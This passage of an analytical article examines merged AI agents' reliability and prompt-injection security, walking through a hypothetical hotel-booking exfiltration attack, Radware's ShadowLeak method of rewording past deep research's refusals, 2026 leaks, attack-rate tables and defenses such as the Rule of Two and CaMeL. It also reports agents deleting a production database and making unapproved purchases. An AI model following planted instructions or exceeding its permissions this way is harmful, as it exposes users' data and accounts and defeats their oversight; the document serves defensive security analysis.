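The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. One benchmark was the 165 practice questions from GAIA, which require research on the web and in files. The other was τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

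Over roughly two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more in which one they use.

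One of the consistency measures makes progress look slower than it is, though. It scores each task as $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the maximum, because it is perfectly consistent. If a better model solves the same task three times out of five, the score drops to 0.04. Someone looking only at this measure would think the agent had got worse, even though it is more useful. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

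The results for wording and confidence are harder to explain away. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when someone rephrased a request without changing its meaning. The newest models were somewhat better at this, but the weakness still matters because users of a general assistant phrase their requests in many ways.

Agents' stated confidence now matches their average success rate better than it used to, especially in Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks could report 70% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated without showing the user which 30% to check. Agents have become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

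GAIA's tasks are closer to a merged agent's work than τ-bench's are, so agents' poor results on GAIA are a bad sign. The researchers think that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. If they are right, a narrow agent with a fixed set of jobs should be easier to make reliable than a general one. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than breadth. The study also used only one harness for each and did not compare a merged agent with specialists on the same work.

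How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable because programmers could review the code before using it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements give a more optimistic picture. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new,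 harder tasks with checkable answers.

The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person, and an agent usually finishes several times faster. The agent fails half of tasks that long, a rate few people would accept from something that books their flights or edits their accounts.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as a user of the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), noted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR estimates both from a logistic curve fitted to the model's results, which can be written as

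$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $H$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be under four minutes and its 99% horizon about thirty seconds.

Those last two numbers are extrapolations and should not be taken literally. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the largest changes both applied to GPT-5, the gap between its two horizons would shrink from more than fivefold to less than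 twofold.

The gap is also less discouraging because horizons are growing so fast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a fivefold gap equals eight or nine months of progress. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very close. If METR is right, dependable agents are possible but will take longer. The Princeton results are a reason for some doubt, but they measure consistency on a fixed set of tasks, while METR measures how quickly agents become able to do longer tasks, and the two can improve at different speeds.

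The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR had few very long tasks at that point, and had often guessed how long they would take a human instead of measuring it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that adding uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

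A doubling of an AI's time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

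### Results on mixed work

METR's time horizons come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A merged office assistant gets a lot of messy work. It may have to search for some figures, take others from a website, analyse them with code and write something that a manager will accept.

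Agents can score very high when a task needs only one skill and a program can check the result. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified using only the screen. Results on real work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The two models in the title also fell short, although they lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Work that falls short of this demanding standard can still save someone time, but a person has to find and fix what is wrong with it.

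METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are unsurprising because the models' training depends so much on checkable answers.

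*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Naam estimates METR's 80% horizon for each model from its score on Epoch's index. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the leading models of September 2026, he projects a horizon of 26.7 hours.

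The size of this gap is partly due to the method. Naam compares real work with a projection from an index, not with horizons that METR measured for the same models. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he addresses. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a company would be unwise to leave an agent alone with a day of office work because it has a 27-hour horizon on software tasks.

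### Factual errors in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent made more factual errors than a narrower system from the same family. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with o3, a reasoning model, with web browsing turned on:

| Test | Measure | ChatGPT agent | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Correct | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| | Wrong | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | Correct | 94.3% | 96.6% |
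| | Wrong | 4.3% | 2.4% |

The merged agent gave wrong answers about 1.7 times as often on SimpleQA and 1.8 times as often on PersonQA. OpenAI attributed the SimpleQA result to the agent's more thorough research, which it said had exposed possible flaws in the answer key. For example, if the key repeats a mistake from Wikipedia, an agent that checks several sources could give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

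This probably explains some of the difference, but how much is unclear. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, so the gap is roughly 130 answers, and OpenAI did not say how many of those answers it had found to be correct. It also did not offer this explanation for PersonQA, where the relative gap was slightly larger.

The comparison shows that a system with added abilities can be less accurate at research. It does not prove that merging caused the errors, because the two 2025 systems, ChatGPT agent and o3, differed in their training as well as their tools. By these scores, a user who needed only a fact would have been better off with o3, the narrower system.

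### When a mistake becomes an action

A factual error in a research report does no harm until someone relies on it. Deep research could only read, so a person always had to decide what to do next. A merged agent can act on its own conclusions. If it gets a hotel's cancellation policy wrong, it may book a room that the user can't get a refund for. If it mistakes original files for duplicates, it may delete them.

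The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* gives buying the wrong product as an example of this risk. The agent could also accidentally reveal private information, perhaps by typing something from the user's email into an online form. OpenAI tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of such a leak, and it passed all eight. This is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to show that leaks are rare. An agent that leaked data on a quarter of such tasks would still pass all eight about 10% of the time.

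An agent can also cause damage while doing what the user asked, as in Fulford's hypothetical example of a shopping agent that makes a hundred purchases. A benchmark that checks only whether the user got the product would count that as a success. Fulford's colleague Casey Chu told Sequoia Capital that the real model was sometimes "a bit too overeager to complete your task".

For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues examined everything the agents did on τ-bench, using a language model as the judge, instead of only the final result. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The researchers calculate a safety score as

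$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a moderate violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.98. So does an agent that commits a serious one on 2%, which could be far worse if it means exposing a customer's data. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good performance elsewhere could not hide such cases.

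Rabanser and colleagues cite two accidents from 2025 that show how this happens outside a test. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on, although it had been instructed not to. OpenAI's Operator skipped a required confirmation step and made a purchase the user hadn't approved. Both agents had been told or trained not to do these things, but they still had the access to do them.

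Both of these agents were specialists, so accidents of this kind can happen without merging. Merging increases the number of mistakes that can cause one. Operator could buy the wrong thing after misreading a shopping page, and a merged agent could also do so after misreading an email, a spreadsheet or a report it wrote earlier.

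## How planted instructions pass from one tool to another

An attacker can also cause an agent to make a harmful mistake by putting text where the agent will read it during its work and treat it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named this prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, but a language model has no such internal separation between instructions and other text.

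### One sequence of tokens

The harness joins the company's rules, the user's request and everything the tools return into one sequence of tokens, which the model uses to predict what comes next. Markers can show where a web page starts and ends, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight. But the same network processes every token, and a page has to influence the model's next step to be useful. Only what the model learned in training limits the kind of influence the page has, so the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next.

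Many legitimate tasks also require the agent to follow instructions written by strangers. If a user asks the agent to check in to a hotel, the hotel's email may contain a link and a list of details to enter there. A fraudulent email can look the same. The two emails differ in who wrote them and whether the user would want the result, but the text doesn't always show either. Ignoring every instruction it reads would protect the agent from this attack, but would also prevent it from completing legitimate tasks such as the hotel check-in.

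Companies can train models to resist planted instructions and add filters that look for them. Willison is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a "failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the text until one version works.

### An attack on the Lisbon trip

Suppose the agent from the earlier example is researching hotels in Lisbon, and the user has connected their email. An attack could go like this:

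1. The attacker adds text to a hotel's page, perhaps inside a guest review. The hotel may know nothing about it. The text can be invisible to people, for example in white letters on a white background.
2. The agent opens the page, and the harness adds the planted text to the context along with the prices and reviews.
3. The model takes the text for part of the job and searches the user's email for the private details it mentions.
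4. The model opens a web address that contains those details. The attacker owns the site, and its server records every address that anyone requests.
5. The agent returns to the hotels and finishes the booking.

Both tools worked correctly. The email connector answered a request from the user's agent, with the user's permission, and the browser opened a page. Someone inspecting either tool alone might find nothing wrong, because the harm came from the order in which the agent used them.

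The shared workspace can also make the attack last longer. If the agent copies the planted text into its notes, the text can influence the booking an hour later, when the hotel's page is no longer in the context.

This attack would have been much harder with the separate products of early 2025. Deep research could read the hotel's page but could not search the user's inbox. The user would have had to copy the planted instruction into Operator, and most people would notice a line about their old emails in a list of hotels.

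### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is a simple test for this danger. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send data out. OpenAI's products had them in different amounts:

| Product | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, as first released | Web pages and documents | Only what the user typed or uploaded | Requests for web addresses |
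| Deep research with Gmail connected | Web pages and incoming email | The inbox | Requests for web addresses |
| Operator | Web pages | Any account the user had logged in to | Forms, messages and web addresses |
| ChatGPT agent | Web pages, email and files | Connected accounts, logged-in websites and files | Forms, messages and web addresses |

The last column is easy to underestimate because even an agent that only reads web pages sends out the address of each page it requests, and that address can contain a name or a password. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can leak data in the same way.

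Email is a difficult case because the inbox holds the user's secrets and anyone can add text to it. A browser is similar once the user has logged in to a site. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible entry point for planted instructions, and notes that a browser agent can then click, fill in forms and download files for the attacker.

By this test, Operator already had all three elements whenever the user was logged in to an account. Willison's list of products that researchers had successfully attacked includes Operator in February 2025, the month after its release. ChatGPT agent added more of each element and more ways to combine them.

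### Counting the paths

One way to see the effect of merging is to count paths. Each path consists of one untrusted source, one private store and one outlet. A hypothetical research product reads web pages and public documents (two sources), keeps the user's notes (one store) and can request web addresses (one outlet), so it has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 paths. A hypothetical office product reads incoming email (one source), can open the inbox and the calendar (two stores), and can send email or submit web forms (two outlets), so it has 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 paths.

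Separately, the products have six paths between them. Merged, they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The 21 new ones all cross the old boundary, such as a web page that makes the agent read the calendar and email it to someone. In general, merging gives

$$\left(\sum_i u_i\right)\left(\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_i o_i\right) \quad\text{paths instead of}\quad \sum_i u_i\, s_i\, o_i$$

where $u_i$, $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the numbers of untrusted sources, private stores and outlets in product $i$. If someone merges $n$ products of the same size that share nothing, the number of paths rises by a factor of $n^2$. Five such products would have 25 times as many paths together as apart.

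The merged agent isn't necessarily 25 times as dangerous, because the count treats a path to the user's calendar as equal to a path to their password-reset emails. An attacker needs only one path and will probably choose the easiest, so if the office product already had an easy one, the other 26 may add little risk. Real products also overlap, so two that both send data out through a browser give the merged agent only one outlet.

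Closing one of the three outlets removes nine paths, and closing all three removes every path. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it took steps in this direction by turning off ChatGPT's memory and restricting the terminal's internet access.

In other ways the count is too low. It leaves out attacks that need no private data, such as planted text that makes an agent buy something, delete a file or give the user a false answer. It also includes only the outlets the designers know about, and several leaks in 2026 came through outlets they had missed.

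### OpenAI's tests of the merged agent

OpenAI expected merging to raise the stakes. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned that prompt injection could have a higher impact than in its earlier launches because the agent had access to more tools simultaneously. It also tested how often the model resisted planted instructions, and compared the results with two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and a later one based on o3:

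| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Refusing to send out data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Refusing to fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The merged agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages. It failed 5% of the time, less than half as often as the newer Operator. But it was worse than the newer Operator at resisting attempts to steal sensitive information, especially in the last test, where the agent would have to find the information first. In that test, which is the closest to the attack on the Lisbon trip, the merged agent failed 33% of the time and the newer Operator failed 25% of the time.

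The evidence that merging caused that gap is weak. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases in each test. If each test had 100 cases, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The agents also used different models with different training. All the theft tests used the visual browser, so they did not measure the new risk that merging creates, which is that a web page could lead the agent to an email connector.

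The failure rates also do not predict how often a real attack would work. OpenAI based the visual browser tests on scenarios that hired attackers had found, which makes them harder than ordinary browsing. It tested the model alone, without the filters, confirmations and other defences in the finished product. The results do show that the model could not be the only defence in July 2025, because it handed over the data in a third of these hard cases.

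### ShadowLeak

A defender of merging can reply that the separate products were never fully separate. The best evidence is an attack on deep research that became public in September 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers emailed hidden instructions to a user who had connected Gmail to deep research. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the planted email, took an employee's name and address from another message, and put them into a web address the researchers controlled.

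The user didn't have to click anything and saw no sign of the leak. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer's security software couldn't block it.

The attack took some effort to develop. Deep research refused when the researchers asked plainly for the data, and again when they disguised the request as the user's own. They then worked out which tool could open a web address and wrote instructions to use it and to retry after failures. The agent still would not put readable personal details into an address, so they had it disguise the details first. This version worked every time in repeated tests. The agent's safety training had blocked crude attempts, but the researchers could easily keep trying.

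Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, so it was still open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July. There is little doubt that the flaw was real. Radware sells protection for AI agents and has an interest in alarming people about them, but SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw after hearing from Radware.

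ShadowLeak shows that a product sold for one purpose can have the whole trifecta. It is weaker evidence that separation is useless, because the attack needed an inbox and the open web in the same agent. Deep research had access only to the web when it was first released. By the time of the attack, OpenAI had begun to merge it with other services by adding connectors, although the product kept its name. Radware argues that the same attack would work through other connectors, with the instructions in a shared file, a calendar invitation or a chat message.

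A single tool can be enough for planted instructions to expose private data. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public bug reports (which anyone can write), open private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them. Keeping that connector in its own product would not have helped. Security depends on which sources, data stores and outlets one agent can use together, and the number of apps on the user's screen is a poor guide to that.

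### Leaks in the merged products of 2026

Researchers have continued to find leaks in the newer office agents. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects three from the first seven months of 2026:

- **Claude Cowork, January.** Cowork could send data only to a list of approved internet addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers. The security firm PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make Cowork upload the user's files there, into the attacker's account.
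- **Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May.** The agent could email the user without asking, which sounds harmless. But the emails could contain images from outside websites, and loading an image could send the attacker a link for downloading the user's files.
- **Claude's web tool, July.** In ordinary chats, Claude could not open an address that it had made up, so it could not simply add the user's name to one. It could follow links on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing links. He also got their home city and employer.

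The designers of all three products had thought about how data might leak, but in each case they allowed a route that seemed safe, and someone exploited it. Anthropic has since stopped the web tool from following links in pages it has fetched. But a merged agent has more tools than a chatbot, and each new one may have a side effect that nobody realized could leak data.

### Attack rates in 2026

Models now resist planted instructions much better than ChatGPT agent did, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still seriously vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

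In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller set of results for Claude Fable 5.1. Some cover the model with few defences, and others come closer to the finished product:

| Test | What Anthropic tested | Attacks that succeeded without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | The model | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | The model | 1.0% | Not reported |
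| Coding, strongest attacker | The model, then with probes | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | The model, then with probes | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | The model in Cowork's harness, then with auto mode | 2.64% | 0% |

Probes automatically check what a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a second check that can block the agent's actions. The browsing test with auto mode is the only test in the table that resembles a whole product. Cowork always runs the probes, so its users never use the unprotected version, which failed 2.64% of the time.

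Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI models, built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and others. It contains 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best non-Claude model, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most other non-Claude models. Users of other companies' merged assistants may therefore be at greater risk than the Claude figures suggest, although those products may have defences that the benchmark did not cover.

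The benchmark changes over time. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started to include its handling of blocked requests in the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. Still, a low success rate for known attacks is only modest reassurance about future ones.

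The coding results depend even more on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an AI attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The first version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes. A version with longer training and more varied attacks succeeded in 56.87% against the same model in the same scenarios. With probes added, this stronger version still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically favourable to the attacker, because it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually can't do that, and repeated failures may get them detected.

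Most of the successful coding attacks worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's software passes a request to the older model if it looks like dangerous hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests, including every successful attack. Anthropic's figures imply that attacks on the older model succeeded almost nine times in ten. The safeguard against hacking had therefore sent the agent's work to a model less resistant to planted instructions.

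None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison may overstate the newer model's security, because the software had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks. This matters little to users, because the security of a merged assistant that switches between models depends on which model reads the planted text.

In Anthropic's browsing test, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, each tried ten times. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share that an attacker could break might still be as high as 2.7%. They were not random, since Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practised on the current product might do better. The test also covers only text that the agent reads in a browser, so it does not measure how often an instruction in a calendar invitation could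 make the agent open a file and send it out through a form.

A low success rate is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can target many people. As Anthropic notes, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would compromise one of them on average. In practice, the successes would probably be clustered, because an email that works once is likely to work on many users of the same model, while most other emails would fail on everyone.

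### Whether companies expect to solve it

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting it began to offer in June 2026, is consistent with that view. The setting restricts outgoing requests, but OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, states that planted instructions can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and affect its answers. OpenAI's head of security recommended the mode for people at elevated risk, not for everyone. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

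People at Anthropic have been more optimistic, at least about Claude Code. Cat Wu, who works on it, said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" in the categories that concerned it most. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models. The test covered the product, including its safeguards, and used scenarios Anthropic had not seen.

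Anthropic's formal publications contain more caveats. The September results for Fable 5.1 come with a warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

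Willison would like to believe the Claude Code result but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that he thinks auto mode could miss. In it, the instructions for an ordinary piece of software include a routine setup step, which downloads a program that steals the data. The text would not look like an attack, because programmers follow such steps every day. He has responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

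## Limiting what the agent can reach at once

A company can limit an agent's access without going back to separate products. The user keeps one assistant, and the harness restricts which data and tools it can combine at any moment. Planted text may still fool the model, but the attack fails if it needs data or a tool that the assistant can't reach.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest limit of this kind. Meta offers it as a stopgap until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. It concerns three properties:

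- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If a job needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The properties resemble Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C covers more than sending data out. It also includes buying, booking and deleting, so the rule applies to attacks that don't steal data as well.

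For a travel assistant, Meta suggests leaving A and B on and controlling C. The user confirms every reservation or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses that it has put together itself. This would have stopped the attack on the Lisbon trip, which hid private details in an address. A developer could also split the trip into phases with different access:

| Phase | Properties | What the harness allows | What planted text could still do |
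|---|---|---|---|
| Research hotels | A and C | The open web, in a browser with no saved logins | Push a bad hotel up the shortlist |
| Find free dates | A and B | Reading the calendar, with no way to send anything | Cause the agent to report the wrong dates, if it is in an invitation |
| Book | A, B and C | The chosen hotel's site and the user's details, with the user's approval | Change the room or add an extra that the user overlooks |
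| Add the calendar entry | B and C | One new entry with dates and an address that software has checked | Very little |

Starting a new session for each phase helps only if the planted text isn't carried over. If the new session rereads the agent's research notes, it also reads any instruction copied into them. To prevent this, the harness would have to pass on much less, such as only a hotel's name, a price and two dates. That leaves no room for an instruction, but it also omits useful details such as building work next door.

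Meta also lets an agent change its access partway through a session. It could research on the open web with A and C, then gain access to private data if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. This would work for someone checking visa rules against their own documents, but not for someone booking a trip, because the agent must communicate again to make the booking. The booking therefore depends on the user's approval, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

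### Separating the planner from the reader

The Rule of Two limits the whole agent at once. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, a planner that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reader that sees the text but has no tools. For the trip, this "dual LLM" design would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and decides to collect hotel prices, choose the cheapest central hotel and book it.
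2. The harness fetches each hotel's page and gives it to the reader with a narrow question, such as the price per night.
3. Ordinary software stores the reader's answer under a label, such as PRICE_1. The planner can refer to the label but can't see the answer.
4. The planner asks for a booking at the hotel with the lowest price, and the software fills in the name.

If a review contains an instruction to search the user's inbox, the reader may try to follow it but has no access to the inbox, and the planner never receives the review.

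*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do | What work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
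| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Anything that requires reading a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email | Choosing a step because of what an earlier one found |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Free-form comparison of several documents |
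| Dual LLM | A planner directs a reader that has no tools | Falsify the values that the reader returns | Plans that depend on the planner seeing the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses | Work that nobody can lay out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself | Answers that take account of the user's exact words |

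Map-reduce would suit the hotel shortlist. If a separate model scores each hotel's reviews, a malicious review can raise its own hotel's score but can't make the agent reject another hotel. A dishonest owner could achieve much the same with a glowing fake review, so the agent is little worse off than a human reader.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant reading a hotel's description, which might contain instructions to choose an expensive suite or put the user's data in the comments field. They recommend a dual LLM or a program written in advance, so that the description can affect only the hotel's rating and not what the assistant does next.

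### CaMeL

Fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the values used in them. Suppose the plan is to email the user's passport details to the chosen hotel. Text planted on the hotel's page could make the reader model return the attacker's email address instead of the hotel's. The planner can't see the address, so it would send the passport details to the attacker.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, was the best-known attempt to close this gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier system works. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of security policies. In the passport example, the tags would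 show that the recipient's address came from a web page and that only certain people may read the passport number. A suitable policy would then block the email.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents use simulated tools such as email and calendars, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). It still completed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. But AgentDojo's tasks are easy to plan, with about five tool calls each, and every tool has a clear name and purpose.

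Tags can also miss a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal proofs to compare designs of this kind. It confirms that planted text can't add a tool call to a fixed plan and can only make an answer wrong. Without tags, that is enough to steal data, because the reader can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Tags stop this, but they may not stop a leak through the program's choices. For example, a plan might open a hotel's page on accessible rooms if the user's medical notes mention a wheelchair, and its main page otherwise. The agent sends no private text, but the hotel can infer something about the user's health from which page the agent requested.

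*CaMeLoT* later extended CaMeL with temporal logic, a way to write rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to teams of agents. Each agent treats what it receives through its tools as untrusted data, so an instruction that one sub-agent picks up can't redirect the coordinator.

### Planning without seeing the screen

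Computer use is a much harder case, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, and the screen is full of untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write the whole program before any model reads the screen, so the program has to allow for whatever might appear. For example, it might have the screen-reading model check for a cookie banner, close the banner if there is one, and otherwise go on to the search box. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run.

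The researchers tested this on OSWorld. They took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection and tried them again with it:

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 57% |

The paper's headline figure is 57%, but 28% is more relevant for an agent that gets only one attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the protected agent because the researchers chose tasks that the unprotected agent had already completed, and the unprotected agent might have failed some of them on a second run.

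Protection only slightly reduced the full-benchmark score of UI-TARS, a small, weaker open model. The score was 24.4% without protection and works out at about 22% with one protected attempt. The researchers report an improvement to 29.0%, but that figure allows three attempts, while the 24.4% appears to allow only one.

Performance depended mostly on the planner. On the same 60 tasks, three very different screen-reading models scored within 3.3 points of each other. Better planners should therefore reduce the performance lost to this design without weakening its protection. The design needed only modest extra computing, using about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Fides, a similar design that consults the planner again before every step, used nearly 30 times as many.

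Foerster and colleagues call the remaining weakness branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can trick the reader into choosing a harmful branch. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie banner. The plan allowed for cookie banners, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both defences.

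CaMeL's tags don't help much here, because a policy can allow or forbid sending an email to a certain address, but a click at a certain point on the screen could trigger any action. This is another reason to prefer connectors, besides speed and cost. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work may already use a plugin instead of its browser when the plugin can do the whole task.

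### Launch restrictions on ChatGPT agent

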